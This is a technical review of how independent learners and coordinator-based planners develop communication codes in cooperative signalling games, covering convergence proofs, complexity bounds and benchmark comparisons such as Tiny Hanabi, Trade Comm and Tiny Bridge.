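A player using win-stay/lose-randomise, the most forgetful rule in the study, repeats whatever worked last time in the same situation and picks at random after a failure. Barrett and Zollman proved that two such players reach a perfect code with probability 1, for any number of states and any nonzero state probabilities. While two states share a signal, the players must fail in at least one of them, and the sender may then happen to choose an unused signal for that state. Once every state has its own signal, the receiver can correct its answers one at a time. The players never leave a perfect code because it produces no failures.

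The randomness is essential. In the two-state game, players who always switch to the other option after a failure never reach a code unless they start in one. They cycle instead, like the two people in the evasion game. Win-stay/lose-randomise is also fragile, because a single misheard signal can undo a finished code. The proof sets no limit on how long the search may take, which matters when there are many possible codes. Still, it shows that players who learn separately from a shared reward don't have to end up in a bad equilibrium.

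### When one state is more likely than another

The two-state theorem of Argiento and colleagues depends on the states being equally likely. If state 1 has probability 0.9, a receiver that ignores the signals and always does act 1 scores 0.9 on average, and a perfect code can add only 0.1.

Suppose state 1 occurs 90% of the time, and the sender uses signal 1 30% of the time in state 1 and 70% of the time in state 2. The signals carry information about the state, but act 1 is the better choice after either one. The probability of state 1 with signal 1 is 0.27, against 0.07 for state 2 with signal 1. For signal 2, the probabilities are 0.63 and 0.03. The receiver is therefore right to ignore the signal, and the sender gets no reward for making its signals clearer while they have no effect.

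When the states are equally likely, any difference in the sender's behaviour between states gives the receiver a reason to respond. When they are not, the difference must be large enough to outweigh the receiver's prior expectation. Babbling then attracts learners from a whole range of starting points, whereas with equally likely states it is a saddle that small accidents can upset. Argiento and colleagues report simulations in which urn learners appear to end up babbling even with two states and two signals.

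Most of the proofs on unequal states concern evolving populations. In the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The results are relevant to learning because, as Hu and colleagues showed, urn learners on average follow an equation of the same form, with pairings of state and signal in place of strategies.

For two equally likely states, Skyrms reports that every equilibrium other than a perfect code is unstable under these dynamics. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, found that this does not hold in general, and that partial communication can evolve with positive probability. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, found that a significant portion of starting points leads to partial communication. These end points form connected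 sets, and a small disturbance could change the outcome, so Hofbauer and Huttegger went on to study a version with mutation. Jäger proved that a positive share of starting points still leads to suboptimal equilibria in games that combine unequal probabilities with costly signals.

Christina Pawlowitsch showed that evolution can get stuck even when all states are equally likely. She worked out which codes are neutrally stable, which roughly means that a small group of deviants can't do better than the population it enters. Some imperfect codes are neutrally stable, including the three-state code above. Hu and colleagues proved that, as long as every signal and act stays in use, the neutrally stable codes are exactly the ones that pass their test for urn learners.

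Forgetting helps here too, but too much of it lowers the average score. Barrett and Zollman simulated three states with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, using a more elaborate reinforcement rule. When players lost 0.1% of their accumulated weights at each update, 36.4% of runs ended with a score below 0.93. At 1%, no runs ended below 0.93, and the average score was 0.986. At 30%, the average fell to 0.937 because the players were also forgetting the good code.

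### A receiver that doesn't have to learn

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) give the strongest recent guarantee in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, but they make the receiver's task much easier. The state is one of K evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. A Q-learning sender observes the state and sends one of K messages, and the receiver picks any number as its answer. When the players' interests coincide, both lose the square of the distance between the answer and the state. The receiver knows the sender's current policy in every round and always gives the best reply, which is the average state given the message.

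Babbling can't last against such a receiver. If the sender becomes slightly more likely to use some message in a low state, the receiver's answer to that message drops at once. The message then gives a higher payoff in low states and a lower one in high states, so the sender learns to use it more in low states and less in high ones, which lowers the receiver's answer further. In the payoff formula for the Lewis game, this is like u − v jumping to 1 or −1 as soon as x and y differ, so that the sender has the full incentive immediately.

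Calvano and colleagues proved that, when the remaining exploration is small enough, any policy the sender settles on must secure most of the gain from full information over no information. With 21 states, their baseline, the minimum is 98% of that gain, and it approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

The 98% comes from limits on how the sender can pool states. States that share a message must be consecutive, the middle state must have messages of its own, and neighbouring pools can differ in size by at most one. With 21 states, the most wasteful arrangement leaves the middle state alone and groups the ten states on each side into pools of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the largest at the ends. The receiver's errors within those pools lose 1.9% of the surplus.

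That figure depends heavily on giving credit for near misses. The same arrangement has only nine pools. If the receiver scored only for naming the exact state, as in a Lewis game, it could be right about one state per pool, or 9 times in 21. A code that secures 98% of the surplus with partial credit would succeed only 43% of the time without it.

The simulations matched the theory. In 1,000 runs that began with babbling, the final policies secured between 98.0% and 99.5% of the surplus. Runs that began with a fully revealing code secured between 98.5% and 99.7%, so every one of these runs lost some of its initial information.

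Exploration noise causes a truthful code to lose distinctions between states. Suppose the sender reports the state truthfully 90% of the time and sends a random message otherwise. The receiver can't tell which messages are random, so it moves its answers towards the middle, 0.5. When it gets the message for 0, its best answer is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. When it gets the message for 0.05, its best answer is 0.095. A sender that observes 0.05 therefore does better by sending the message for 0, because the receiver then answers 0.05. Once the sender learns to do this, the two states share a message and the receiver can no longer tell them apart.

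In the simulations, the sender explored heavily at first and very little by the end. Pools that formed during the heavy exploration often remained after it ended, because they were still equilibria. When Calvano and colleagues reduced exploration very slowly, the sender nearly always found the fully revealing code.

These results do not show that two learners would succeed together. The receiver in this model never has to discover what a message means, and in the extension in the paper's appendix it still learns faster than the sender. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver that lagged behind would do worse, and that communication might even collapse into babbling. Training a sender with a competent receiver is therefore a useful experimental test, because it removes the receiver's half of the joint learning problem.

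### Neural networks and larger games

These theorems cover learners that keep a separate record for each state and each signal. A neural network uses the same weights for all of them, so an update for one state or signal can change what the agent does with another. This can help the agent apply what it learns about one part of a message to other messages. Freeborn points out that standard urn receivers can't do this, because they treat a message made of several parts as a single unit. But sharing weights can also blur distinctions that the players have only just begun to make.

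Two networks also lack the matching counts that keep urn learners from leaning towards opposite codes. They start from different random weights, and each adjusts its own weights differently, so (x − y)(u − v) can be negative.

Step size also matters. In an urn with n balls, one more success shifts the proportions by at most about 1/n, so the effect of early luck fades. A policy-gradient learner with a fixed step size lacks this protection. While the receiver babbles, half of all rounds succeed whatever the sender does, and each success makes the latest signal more likely, so chance alone can lead the sender to send signal 1 almost every time. With the usual softmax policy, the sender's sensitivity to further updates is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the probability of sending signal 1. This is 0.25 when x is 0.5 but about 0.01 when x is 0.99. Random differences could still lead the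 pair to a working code in principle, but by then they are very small, and training stops after a finite number of games.

In larger games, the signalling action often also affects the payoff directly, as in games C and E, so learners start with a preference among signals that has nothing to do with information.

Trade Comm has free signals and equally likely items, but it requires two codes at once. Let p be the chance that player 2 correctly identifies player 1's item, and q the chance that player 1 correctly identifies player 2's. If these events are independent and both players name their own items correctly, the score is pq. Before any code exists, q is 1/12, so an improvement in p raises the score by only a twelfth as much as it would in a one-way game with 12 states. None of the convergence theorems above covers this arrangement. An urn learner that begins with completely random requests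 would wait an average of 20,736 games for its first success, and its behaviour would not change until then.

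## Planning the whole code at once, and what it costs

A single controller that picks both players' actions solves the climbing game easily, because the players have no private information. In Trade Comm, such a controller would have to see both items, which the game forbids. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) keeps the single controller without revealing anything private. It uses an imaginary coordinator that knows only what all the players know and chooses decision rules instead of actions.

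### A coordinator that sees only public events

Nayyar and colleagues call these rules prescriptions. A prescription assigns an action to each piece of private information a player might hold. In game C of the Tiny Hanabi Suite, where player 1 holds card I or II and plays A or B, one prescription is "A with I, B with II". The coordinator issues it without knowing the card. Player 1 then looks at its card and acts, and the coordinator sees only the action.

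The coordinator also keeps a public belief, which gives the probability of every possible deal in light of what all players have seen. Suppose a player takes action a. The coordinator rules out every deal in which the prescription would have produced a different action, and rescales the rest:

new probability of a deal = old probability ÷ total old probability of all deals in which the prescription produces a

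At the start of game C, each of the four deals has probability 1/4. Suppose the coordinator issues "A with I, B with II" and player 1 plays B. Player 1 must then hold II, so the two deals with card I are ruled out and the other two now have probability 1/2 each. The coordinator tells player 2 to answer a if it holds i, for a payoff of 3, and b if it holds ii, for a payoff of 2. If player 1 plays A instead, it must hold I, and the coordinator tells player 2 always to answer a, for a payoff of 3 or 2. Both branches average 2.5, so the first prescription is worth 2.5.

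What an action reveals depends on the whole prescription. If the coordinator had told player 1 to play B with either card, seeing B would have left each of the four deals at probability 1/4. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the update depends on what the player would have done with cards it doesn't hold.

The other three prescriptions for player 1 are worth 1.75, 2 and 2.25, so the coordinator picks the one worth 2.5. Separate learners could get stuck at 2.25 because leaving it required both of them to change. The coordinator avoids this by evaluating each prescription for player 1 with player 2's best reply to it, so it never has to test a new signal on a player 2 that is still answering the old one.

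Nayyar and colleagues proved that this works for any number of players and steps, as long as the players share information in a fixed way and never forget what they have shared. The next public belief depends only on the current one, the prescriptions and the new public information. The expected reward depends only on the current belief and the prescriptions. With the coordinator as the only decision-maker, the team's problem becomes a single-agent problem with a partly hidden state, which standard methods can solve by working backwards from the last step. They also showed how to turn any joint policy into a plan for the coordinator with the same expected reward, and vice versa, so the best plan gives an optimal joint policy.

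Sokota and colleagues explain that the coordinator uses only public information, so each player can run an identical copy of it and nobody has to play that role during the game. The copies receive the same inputs and produce the same prescriptions. The players also all compute the same public belief, so they avoid an endless chain of guesses about what the others believe about their beliefs.

Public information also reduces the search. In an example from Nayyar and colleagues, two players see the same public bit, each sees a private bit, and each makes a yes-or-no choice. Each player can see four combinations of bits and so has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. The coordinator can handle the two values of the public bit separately, with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value, so it compares only 32 pairs in all.

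### What exact planning costs

The coordinator has far more options than any player has actions. In Trade Comm, player 1's first prescription assigns one of 12 utterances to each of 12 items, so there are 12¹², or about 8.9 trillion, possible prescriptions. Scoring all of them at a million per second would take 103 days. At the last step, each player has 144 possible requests for each item it might hold, which makes 144¹², or about 8 × 10²⁵, prescriptions per player.

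The exponent is the number of private situations a player might be in. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) gives a bound of this form for team games, (b + 1)ᵏ prescriptions at a public state, where b is the number of actions and k is the number of private situations that matter there. If players receive new private information at every step, the number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the length of the game. Garrido-Merchán counts 16,384 deterministic joint policies for two agents with two actions and two observations per step, over three steps. By the same count, there are about a billion for four steps and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ for five.

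No algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in every game. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how hard it is to decide whether any joint policy earns at least a given total reward. The game has a fixed number of steps, smaller than its number of states, and its rules are given as complete tables. For a single agent that sees the full state, a computer can answer in time polynomial in the size of the tables. For two or more agents with different partial views, the problem is NEXP-complete.

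NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and they provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. Near-optimal play is no easier in the worst case. Sokota's thesis describes finding an approximately optimal joint policy as NEXP-complete too, and *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) credits this extension to Rabinovich and colleagues.

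In their proof, Bernstein and colleagues turn a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether a given set of tile types can fill an n × n grid so that neighbouring tiles always match. In the game, each of two agents receives the coordinates of a square, one bit at a time, and then names a tile without knowing the other's square. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, clashing tiles for neighbouring squares, or the wrong tile for one specified corner. They can be sure of never losing a point only if a valid tiling exists and both follow it. A square's coordinates take only about 2 log₂ n bits, but a tiling has n² entries, so a game with a short description can require an enormous policy.

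### How much of the failure this explains

Worst-case hardness describes how the work needed to solve the hardest games in a family grows with their size, so we can infer little from it about one small game. Four of the six Tiny Hanabi games have 2² × 2⁴ = 64 deterministic joint policies, game F has 512, and game E has 6,561. A common-payoff game always has at least one optimal deterministic joint policy, so a computer can solve all six games in a fraction of a second by trying every one, but independent Q-learning still failed on three of them.

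Trade Comm has too many joint policies to list, but most of them are equivalent to others. Relabelling the utterances doesn't change a code's value, so player 1's 8.9 trillion rules reduce to 4,213,597 ways of grouping the items. The items are interchangeable too, so only the group sizes matter, and 12 items allow just 77 combinations of sizes. A person can see without comparing these that giving every item its own utterance is best.

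The tiling game also has little to do with inventing a code, since its agents never signal each other. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) is closer to signalling because it studies agents that choose what to share as well as how to act. The planning problem is NP-hard if that choice may depend on an agent's private information, even under conditions that otherwise make planning easier. If the choice depends only on public information, and some further conditions hold, the paper's algorithms solve several kinds of problem in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only a little faster than polynomial time.

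An agent under this restriction can still reveal private information, for example by choosing to share its latest observation. But the shared observation already has a meaning, so the agents don't have to invent a code. In Trade Comm, this would be like giving each player a button that displays its item.

Complexity therefore explains why exact planners become impractical as games grow, and why nobody should expect a fast method that works on every game. But it doesn't explain why learners settle for 2.25 in game C. The early averages and the need for a joint change are enough to explain that.

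### BAD: a coordinator for large games

Foerster and colleagues designed the Bayesian action decoder (BAD) to apply the coordinator approach to two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The opening deal has about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, far too many to store an exact public belief. BAD instead stores separate probabilities for each card and treats the cards as roughly independent.

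BAD simplifies the prescriptions in a similar way. A neural network takes the public information, the public belief and one possible private observation, and outputs a probability for each action. BAD draws an action separately for every possible observation, and these actions together form a prescription, so the network doesn't have to assign a probability to each complete prescription. For player 1's first move in Trade Comm, it would output 12 × 12 = 144 probabilities instead of 8.9 trillion.

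The players agree on a random seed before the game, so they all draw the same prescription. The acting player then looks up the action the prescription assigns to what it sees. To update the belief, BAD samples possible hands, 3,000 at a time during training, and checks which of them would have led to the observed action under the prescription. A policy-gradient method trains the network from the rewards.

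The shared seed removes a conflict between exploring and communicating. Learners need randomness to discover new signals, but random signals make the code harder to read, as they did in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. BAD picks a whole rule at random and tells every player which one it picked, so the receiver can use the information in even an experimental signal.

Sokota and colleagues report that BAD still cannot find the best code in game E, a very small game where that code is worth 10 and the safe action B is worth 8. They attribute this to BAD's approximations, and note that gradient learning with a separate choice for each observation guarantees only a local optimum.

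The payoffs offer a possible explanation. Suppose the team draws the rule "C with I, B with II". Player 2 can then infer from C that player 1 holds I, but an untrained player 2 still gives the right answer only a third of the time. The safe action B therefore looks better at first, as it does with independent learners, and C becomes rarer before player 2 has had much practice answering it.

### CAPI: scoring thousands of prescriptions

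Sokota and colleagues' own method, cooperative approximate policy iteration (CAPI), gives up scale to have a better chance of finding the optimum. At each public decision point, it takes these steps:

1. Propose K prescriptions, using a policy that chooses separately for each private observation, as BAD does. In their experiments, K was 10,000.
2. For each prescription, calculate the expected immediate reward r, every public event o that could follow, its probability p(o), and the public belief it would produce.
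3. Use a neural network to estimate the value v(o) of each resulting belief, and score the prescription as q = r + Σ p(o) v(o).
4. Train the policy towards the prescription with the highest score, and train the value network towards that score.
5. Carry out the prescription with the highest score or, when exploring, a random one from the K proposals.

Training on the highest score helps with the problem in game E. Once player 1 has played C to show that it holds I, player 2 has only nine possible prescriptions. A sample of 10,000 should include the one worth 10, so CAPI can train its value network to assign this belief a value of 10. A method that averages over an untrained player 2's answers would learn a value of 3.33.

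In Trade Comm, good rules are common enough that CAPI can find one by sampling a tiny fraction of the 8.9 trillion possible rules. If its first 10,000 proposals are uniformly random, there is about a 42% chance that at least one gives every item its own utterance. Its later proposals are no longer random, and it found a perfect code in most runs.

Each training episode takes a lot of computation, however, because CAPI follows every public event that could occur, while an ordinary learner plays out just one. CAPI saves some space by marking which private situations remain possible for each player. In Trade Comm, this takes 12 marks per player instead of probabilities for 144 pairs of items. The number of marks can still grow exponentially in longer games, and two-player Hanabi is too large for CAPI.

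### Newer ways to cut the cost

Choosing the players' rules one at a time reduces the computation needed for exact planning. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) shows that a central planner can do this without losing the optimum, even if the players later act simultaneously. In the climbing game, such a planner would assign player 1's action a a value of 11, because it chooses player 2's action next, given a. This makes each choice smaller, but the space of beliefs still grows exponentially.

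Sinha and colleagues accept a local optimum in exchange for polynomial running time. Their agents have limited memory and take turns improving their policies, but at first they maximise a risk-seeking score instead of the average reward:

(1/λ) log E[e^(λX)]

Here X is the total reward, E is the average over chance, and a larger λ gives more weight to high rewards. In the paper's example, two players score 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b, and −10 if they differ. If the partner plays a 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.8 for a and −8.4 for b, so players who take turns maximising their average reward end up scoring 2. With λ = 1, the formula gives about 1.9 for a and 3.7 for b, so the player switches to b and the pair ends up scoring 6. The method then lowers λ until the agents are maximising the ordinary average again. It also changes policies only partway at each update, so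 that no option disappears too early.

Sinha and colleagues' method performed about as well as leading planners on several benchmarks. But risk-seeking alone wouldn't get players out of babbling in the Lewis game, because all signals have the same distribution of payoffs as long as the receiver ignores them.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) avoids methods based on public information because they need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. These methods can handle the 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker, but five-player Hanabi has more than 5 × 10²⁷ deals. Its system, Ataraxos, learns a policy through self-play, making large updates early and smaller ones later. A second network then learns from the finished policy's games to guess the hidden information.

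During play, Ataraxos samples some of these guesses, tries candidate actions under each, and makes one more policy update for the current decision only. It set new records for Hanabi with two to five players. Because this search adjusts a single decision, the shared code probably has to come from self-play.

### What the planners know that independent learners do not

| Method | Knowledge of the rules | Knowledge of the partner |
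|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | Only its own observations and rewards | None |
| Exact coordinator | All probabilities and payoffs | The partner's full prescription at every step |
| BAD | Enough to compute the belief, such as how many copies of each card exist | The partner's full prescription, through a shared network and seed |
| CAPI | All probabilities and payoffs | The partner's full prescription |
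| Sinha and colleagues' method | All probabilities and payoffs | The partner's current policy, which stays fixed during each update |
| Ataraxos | A fast simulator that provides the hidden information during training | The partner uses the same trained system |

Garrido-Merchán makes a similar distinction between planning and learning. An exact planner needs the game's probabilities to update its beliefs, so an agent that doesn't know the rules can't use the method without further assumptions about the game.

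Knowing the partner's rule helps even if the rule is poor. Suppose both Trade Comm players assign utterances to items completely at random. On average, each uses about 7.8 of the 12 utterances. They score (7.8/12)², or about 0.42, if both know both rules and make the best possible requests, compared with 1/144, or about 0.007, if neither knows the other's rule. Players can therefore gain much of the benefit of communication before anyone has looked for a good code.

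The players have that knowledge only if their two copies of the coordinator match in every detail, including how they break ties between equally good codes. Otherwise, they may do no better than partners swapped between separately trained Trade Comm teams. A designer who builds both players can prevent a mismatch by giving them the same program.

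## Test results on small games whose best score is known

In a small game, a planner given the rules can compute the best possible score, which provides a fixed target for learning methods. Without that target, a reward curve is easy to misread. In game E of the Tiny Hanabi Suite, a pair that never signals can score 8 out of 10 by always playing safe. In 12-item Trade Comm, a score of 0.1 is low, but it is 14 times what players get from independent guesses. Knowing the best score lets readers distinguish a method that has learned something from one that has solved the game, and knowing the best score without signalling also helps.

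Sokota and colleagues published the main comparison of this kind in 2021, so it covers the methods of that time. It used three benchmarks: the six Tiny Hanabi games, 12-item Trade Comm and a simplified form of bridge.

### What the benchmarks measure

The Tiny Hanabi payoff tables are short enough to check every rule for player 1 against player 2's best reply. That gives these values:

| Game | Cards and actions per player | Best score if player 1 acts the same with every card | Best score |
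|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 cards, 2 actions | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| B | 2 cards, 2 actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 2 cards, 2 actions | 2 | 2.5 |
| D | 2 cards, 2 actions | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| E | 2 cards, 3 actions | 8 | 10 |
| F | 3 cards, 2 actions | 2.11 | 2.33 |

Game A doesn't test communication, because the best play is for player 1 to always choose B and player 2 to always answer a. Both rules that reveal player 1's card score only 2.

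Game B is game E with player 1's safe action and player 2's matching answer removed and the payoffs divided by ten. Any difference in how learners do on the two games therefore comes from the safe option, not from the code itself.

Trade Comm is much larger. With 12 items, a player making its final request knows its own item, its own utterance and its partner's utterance, so there are 12³ = 1,728 possible situations, with 144 possible requests in each. A learner that keeps a separate value for each request in each situation must learn 248,832 values for this decision alone. A pair also fails to solve the game if two of player 1's items share an utterance, even if everything else is perfect, because it then scores 11 × 12/144, or about 0.92.

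In Abstracted Tiny Bridge, each of two players privately receives one of 12 hands, and they take turns bidding to choose a contract. Their shared payoff depends on the contract, the hand of the player who chose it and the other player's hand. A bid serves two purposes, as an action does in the Tiny Hanabi games. It describes the bidder's hand and commits the pair to a contract. Each bid also leaves fewer bids available. The game has more than 50,000 states before the end of play, compared with 256 in Mars Rover, the largest game in many earlier planning papers.

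In Tiny Bridge, the best coordination-free joint policy known to Sokota and colleagues earns 20.32, and the optimum is close to 21. Two players could therefore earn about 97% of the best score without telling each other anything.

### Two methods designed for teams

Sokota and colleagues compared their planner with five learning methods. Two, ordinary and hysteretic Q-learning, train each player separately. A third is an actor-critic method with a centralised critic. The other two, value decomposition networks (VDN) and the simplified action decoder (SAD), change what the players learn from.

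VDN trains the players' estimates together. It assumes that the value of a joint action is a sum with one term per player,

Q(joint action) = Q₁(player 1's action) + Q₂(player 2's action),

where each term can also depend on what that player has observed. Training adjusts both terms until the sum matches the shared reward. Afterwards, each player simply picks the action with the highest value in its own term. When a partner's bad move lowers the reward, its own term can absorb the loss, so the other player is less likely to abandon a good action.

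A sum of per-player values can't represent every game. Suppose two players each make one of two hidden choices, scoring 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The values of the two matching pairs should total 2, and those of the two mismatched pairs should total 0. But in any sum, both totals contain the same four terms, so they must be equal. If both players choose at random, the best fit is 1/2 for every pair, which gives neither player a reason to prefer either choice.

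SAD deals with the noise that exploration adds to signals. During training, it shows a player's partner both the action the player took and the one it would have taken without exploring. If a Trade Comm player would normally make utterance 5 but randomly makes utterance 8, its partner sees both numbers and knows which one was intended. After training, players stop exploring, so the two actions are always the same and the partner no longer needs the extra information.

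### Tiny Hanabi results

Sokota and colleagues tried nine settings for each method on the Tiny Hanabi games and averaged the results over 32 runs. Their totals for all three benchmarks are below, with a dash for each combination they did not report.

| Method | Tiny Hanabi games solved, of 6 | Trade Comm runs solved, of 32 | Tiny Bridge runs solved, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a coordinator | 6 | – | – |
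| CAPI | – | 30 | 18 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| VDN | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| SAD | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent Q-learning | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Actor-critic, centralised critic | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sokota's thesis reports an earlier round of tests, in which a method solved a game only if its joint policy was optimal after a million episodes in all 30 runs. With tuned settings, every method solved games A, B and D, but independent Q-learning solved none of the others.

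That pattern fits the explanation based on early averages. In game D, player 1 already prefers the best rule when its partner plays randomly. With card I, B averages 1.75 and A averages 1.5, while with card II, A averages 1.5 and B averages 0.5. Game B needs a real code, and independent learners find it every time. Adding the safe option back turns game B into game E, where they no longer find the code reliably.

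Game C was the hardest. None of the methods without a coordinator solved it at any setting.

Game F is less clear. The early averages lead player 1 to choose the wrong action with one of its three cards, but once player 2 has adapted to that mistake, player 1 can correct it alone. Independent Q-learning's results were also borderline. It solved game F in the thesis's first batch of runs but failed when Sokota reran the chosen setting.

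Other methods also lost games on the rerun:

| Method | Games solved in the first batch, best setting | Games solved when rerun with that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 4 | 3 |
| The same with VDN's sum | 5 | 4 |
| SAD | 5 | 4 |
| Q-learning with a coordinator | 6 | 6 |

The thesis attributes this to selection. The best of the nine settings did well partly by luck, and some of that luck disappears the second time. A gap of one game between two learning methods therefore means little, especially when a single bad run in 30 is enough to lose a game. The gap between the learners and the coordinator held up in both batches.

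The thesis also tested a much cruder coordinator, which observes nothing and picks a complete joint policy before the deal. It too solved all six games, although some settings needed more than a million episodes. This coordinator never works out what a signal reveals, so in games this small it is enough to choose and score both players' rules together, without keeping a public belief.

SAD performed worse when combined with VDN's sum. Its best setting solved five games in the first batch without the sum and three with it. Sokota suggests that a player who has been told about its partner's exploration perhaps shouldn't help set the value of that exploration.

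### Trade Comm results

CAPI, the planner that scores thousands of prescriptions at each decision, trained for 2,000 episodes. It solved 12-item Trade Comm in 30 of 32 runs and nearly solved it in the other two. The five learning methods ran for 24 hours, up to 100 million episodes, and none solved the game in any of their 32 runs.

The failures differed in degree. VDN and the actor-critic method scored barely above 1/144, the score for independent guesses. Independent Q-learning, hysteretic Q-learning and SAD scored far higher, so they had learned a good part of a code.

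VDN probably struggles in Trade Comm because it estimates the value of a joint action by adding one term per player. Both players make their final requests in private, and the requests have to fit together, much as in the matching game above. In the Tiny Hanabi games, player 2 sees player 1's action before answering, so player 2's term can take that action into account. Sokota and colleagues also attribute VDN's problem to the additive assumption. They suspect that the actor-critic method struggles because its policy is random. A trade needs two correct utterances and two correct requests, so if players get each one right 90% of the time, they succeed in only about 0.9⁴, or 66%, of games.

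The thesis used a harder version with 15 items, where independent guesses score 1/225. CAPI solved 25 of 32 runs and came close in the other seven. Independent Q-learning and SAD again solved none, but the thesis plots their scores on a scale from 0.5 to 1, so they seem to have learned most of a code. People who had got this far by trial and error would probably notice the few items that still shared a name and give them different ones. An independent learner can only try another utterance now and then, while its partner still interprets that utterance the old way.

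SAD did especially badly with 15 items, and Sokota has a plausible explanation. An utterance in Trade Comm changes only what the partner hears, so the main reason to try a new one is to see how the partner responds. But SAD also tells the partner what the speaker would normally have said, so the partner can respond to that instead, and the speaker learns less about the new utterance.

Neural networks did much worse in a separate test with 10 items and 10 utterances. Sokota and colleagues tried 320 combinations of settings for independent deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the table of values with a neural network, and 90 for A2C, an actor-critic method. The best DQN pairs scored about 0.12. No A2C pair scored more than 0.01, which is the score for independent guesses.

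Even the score of 0.12 is weak evidence of a code. Two players who always guess that their partner holds the same item as they do score almost as high in this version, 0.10, without listening to each other. Learners could fall into this habit, or into another fixed pairing of items, by repeating whatever happened to work. One would have to examine the players' utterances to tell whether they were communicating.

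### Tiny Bridge results

On Tiny Bridge, CAPI solved the game in 18 of 32 runs within 100,000 episodes, while the other methods never solved it in 10 million. Its lead was less clear than in Trade Comm. According to the thesis, three CAPI runs finished below many of the independent Q-learning and SAD runs, probably because the network that estimates the value of each public belief was hard to train on this game.

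Independent Q-learning's scores varied the most between runs. Some runs matched or beat SAD, but a few ended below 20.32, the score players can get without using signals to coordinate.

### How fair was the comparison?

CAPI's 2,000 episodes and the ordinary learners' 100 million measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that CAPI is 50,000 times as efficient. An ordinary learner's episode is one deal played once, while CAPI's covers every possible public event. In Trade Comm, CAPI plans the first utterance at one decision point, the reply at up to 12, and the final requests at up to 144, counting both players' requests as one decision. With 10,000 prescriptions at each of these 157 points, CAPI can score about 1.6 million prescriptions in an episode and 3 billion in a full run. Each score accounts for all the deals still possible at that point.

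CAPI also knows the game's rules, including which trades would succeed with which items. The learners had to discover this from rewards that were nearly always 0 at first. The experiment therefore compares planning with learning, and it can't separate the advantage CAPI gets from choosing whole decision rules from the advantage it gets from knowing the game. The crude coordinator in the Tiny Hanabi tests is better evidence that choosing the players' decision rules together matters, although its problem, as the thesis sets it up, also has no randomness, so it avoided the noise of individual deals.

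The tests of neural networks were short. Each run had 5 million steps, and each combination of settings had three runs. Two players who make random requests in the 10-item game succeed once in 10,000 games. Even if every step had been a whole game, random play would have produced only about 500 successes, while there are 10,000 possible combinations of two items and two utterances to learn about. The whole search, over more than 1,200 runs, took 45 hours. The results show that these methods don't find a code quickly, but longer training might have changed the result.

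In other respects, Sokota and colleagues set up the tests in the learners' favor. The five methods in the main comparison used tables because these had outperformed neural networks in early trials. The researchers also tuned the starting values for exploration and step size, trying 25 combinations for Trade Comm and nine for Tiny Bridge. The scores for these two games are for the best joint policy found at any point in a run, so a learner that reached a perfect code and then lost it would still have counted as a success, but no learner reached one.

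The benchmark covered only five independent learning methods, so it doesn't show whether some other rule for separate learners would succeed. It did not include win-stay/lose-randomise, the simple rule that provably finds a perfect code in one-way signalling games. Nobody has proved that this rule works in Trade Comm, where a failed trade doesn't reveal which player made the mistake, and it might take far too long.

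### A sender that avoids ambiguous messages

Bhatt and Buro (2021), in *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, tested separate learners on even simpler games and changed only the sender. They combined signalling with the payoffs of the climbing game. The sender sees one of three equally likely states and sends a message, which has no cost. The receiver then picks one of three acts:

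| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With a separate message for each state, the players average (11 + 7 + 5)/3 = 7.67. Independent Q-learners often used the same message for states 2 and 3 instead. The receiver's best reply to that message is act 3, which scores 6 in state 2 and 5 in state 3, so the average falls only slightly, to 7.33.

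The pair then has little to gain by changing and risks a large loss. If the sender tries an unused message in state 2, a receiver that has not learned what it means may choose act 1, for a payoff of −30. If the receiver picks at random, the average payoff is −5.67, compared with 6 for the old message. Bhatt and Buro also suggest that because the two payoffs in state 2 are close, the agents have no incentive to tell the states apart.

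In their method, the sender imagines a receiver that knows the sender's current habits and uses them to infer the state. It then sends the message that would make this receiver most confident of the true state:

chosen message = the m with the highest p(m | s) / Σ p(m | s′) p(s′)

Here s is the true state, p(m | s) is how often the sender's learned policy would use message m in that state, and the sum runs over all states s′. If the sender's policy favours the same message in states 2 and 3, this receiver would give each state probability 1/2. The rule assigns probability 1 to any message the sender's policy doesn't use, so the sender switches to one of those. The real receiver is an ordinary Q-learner and does not reason this way.

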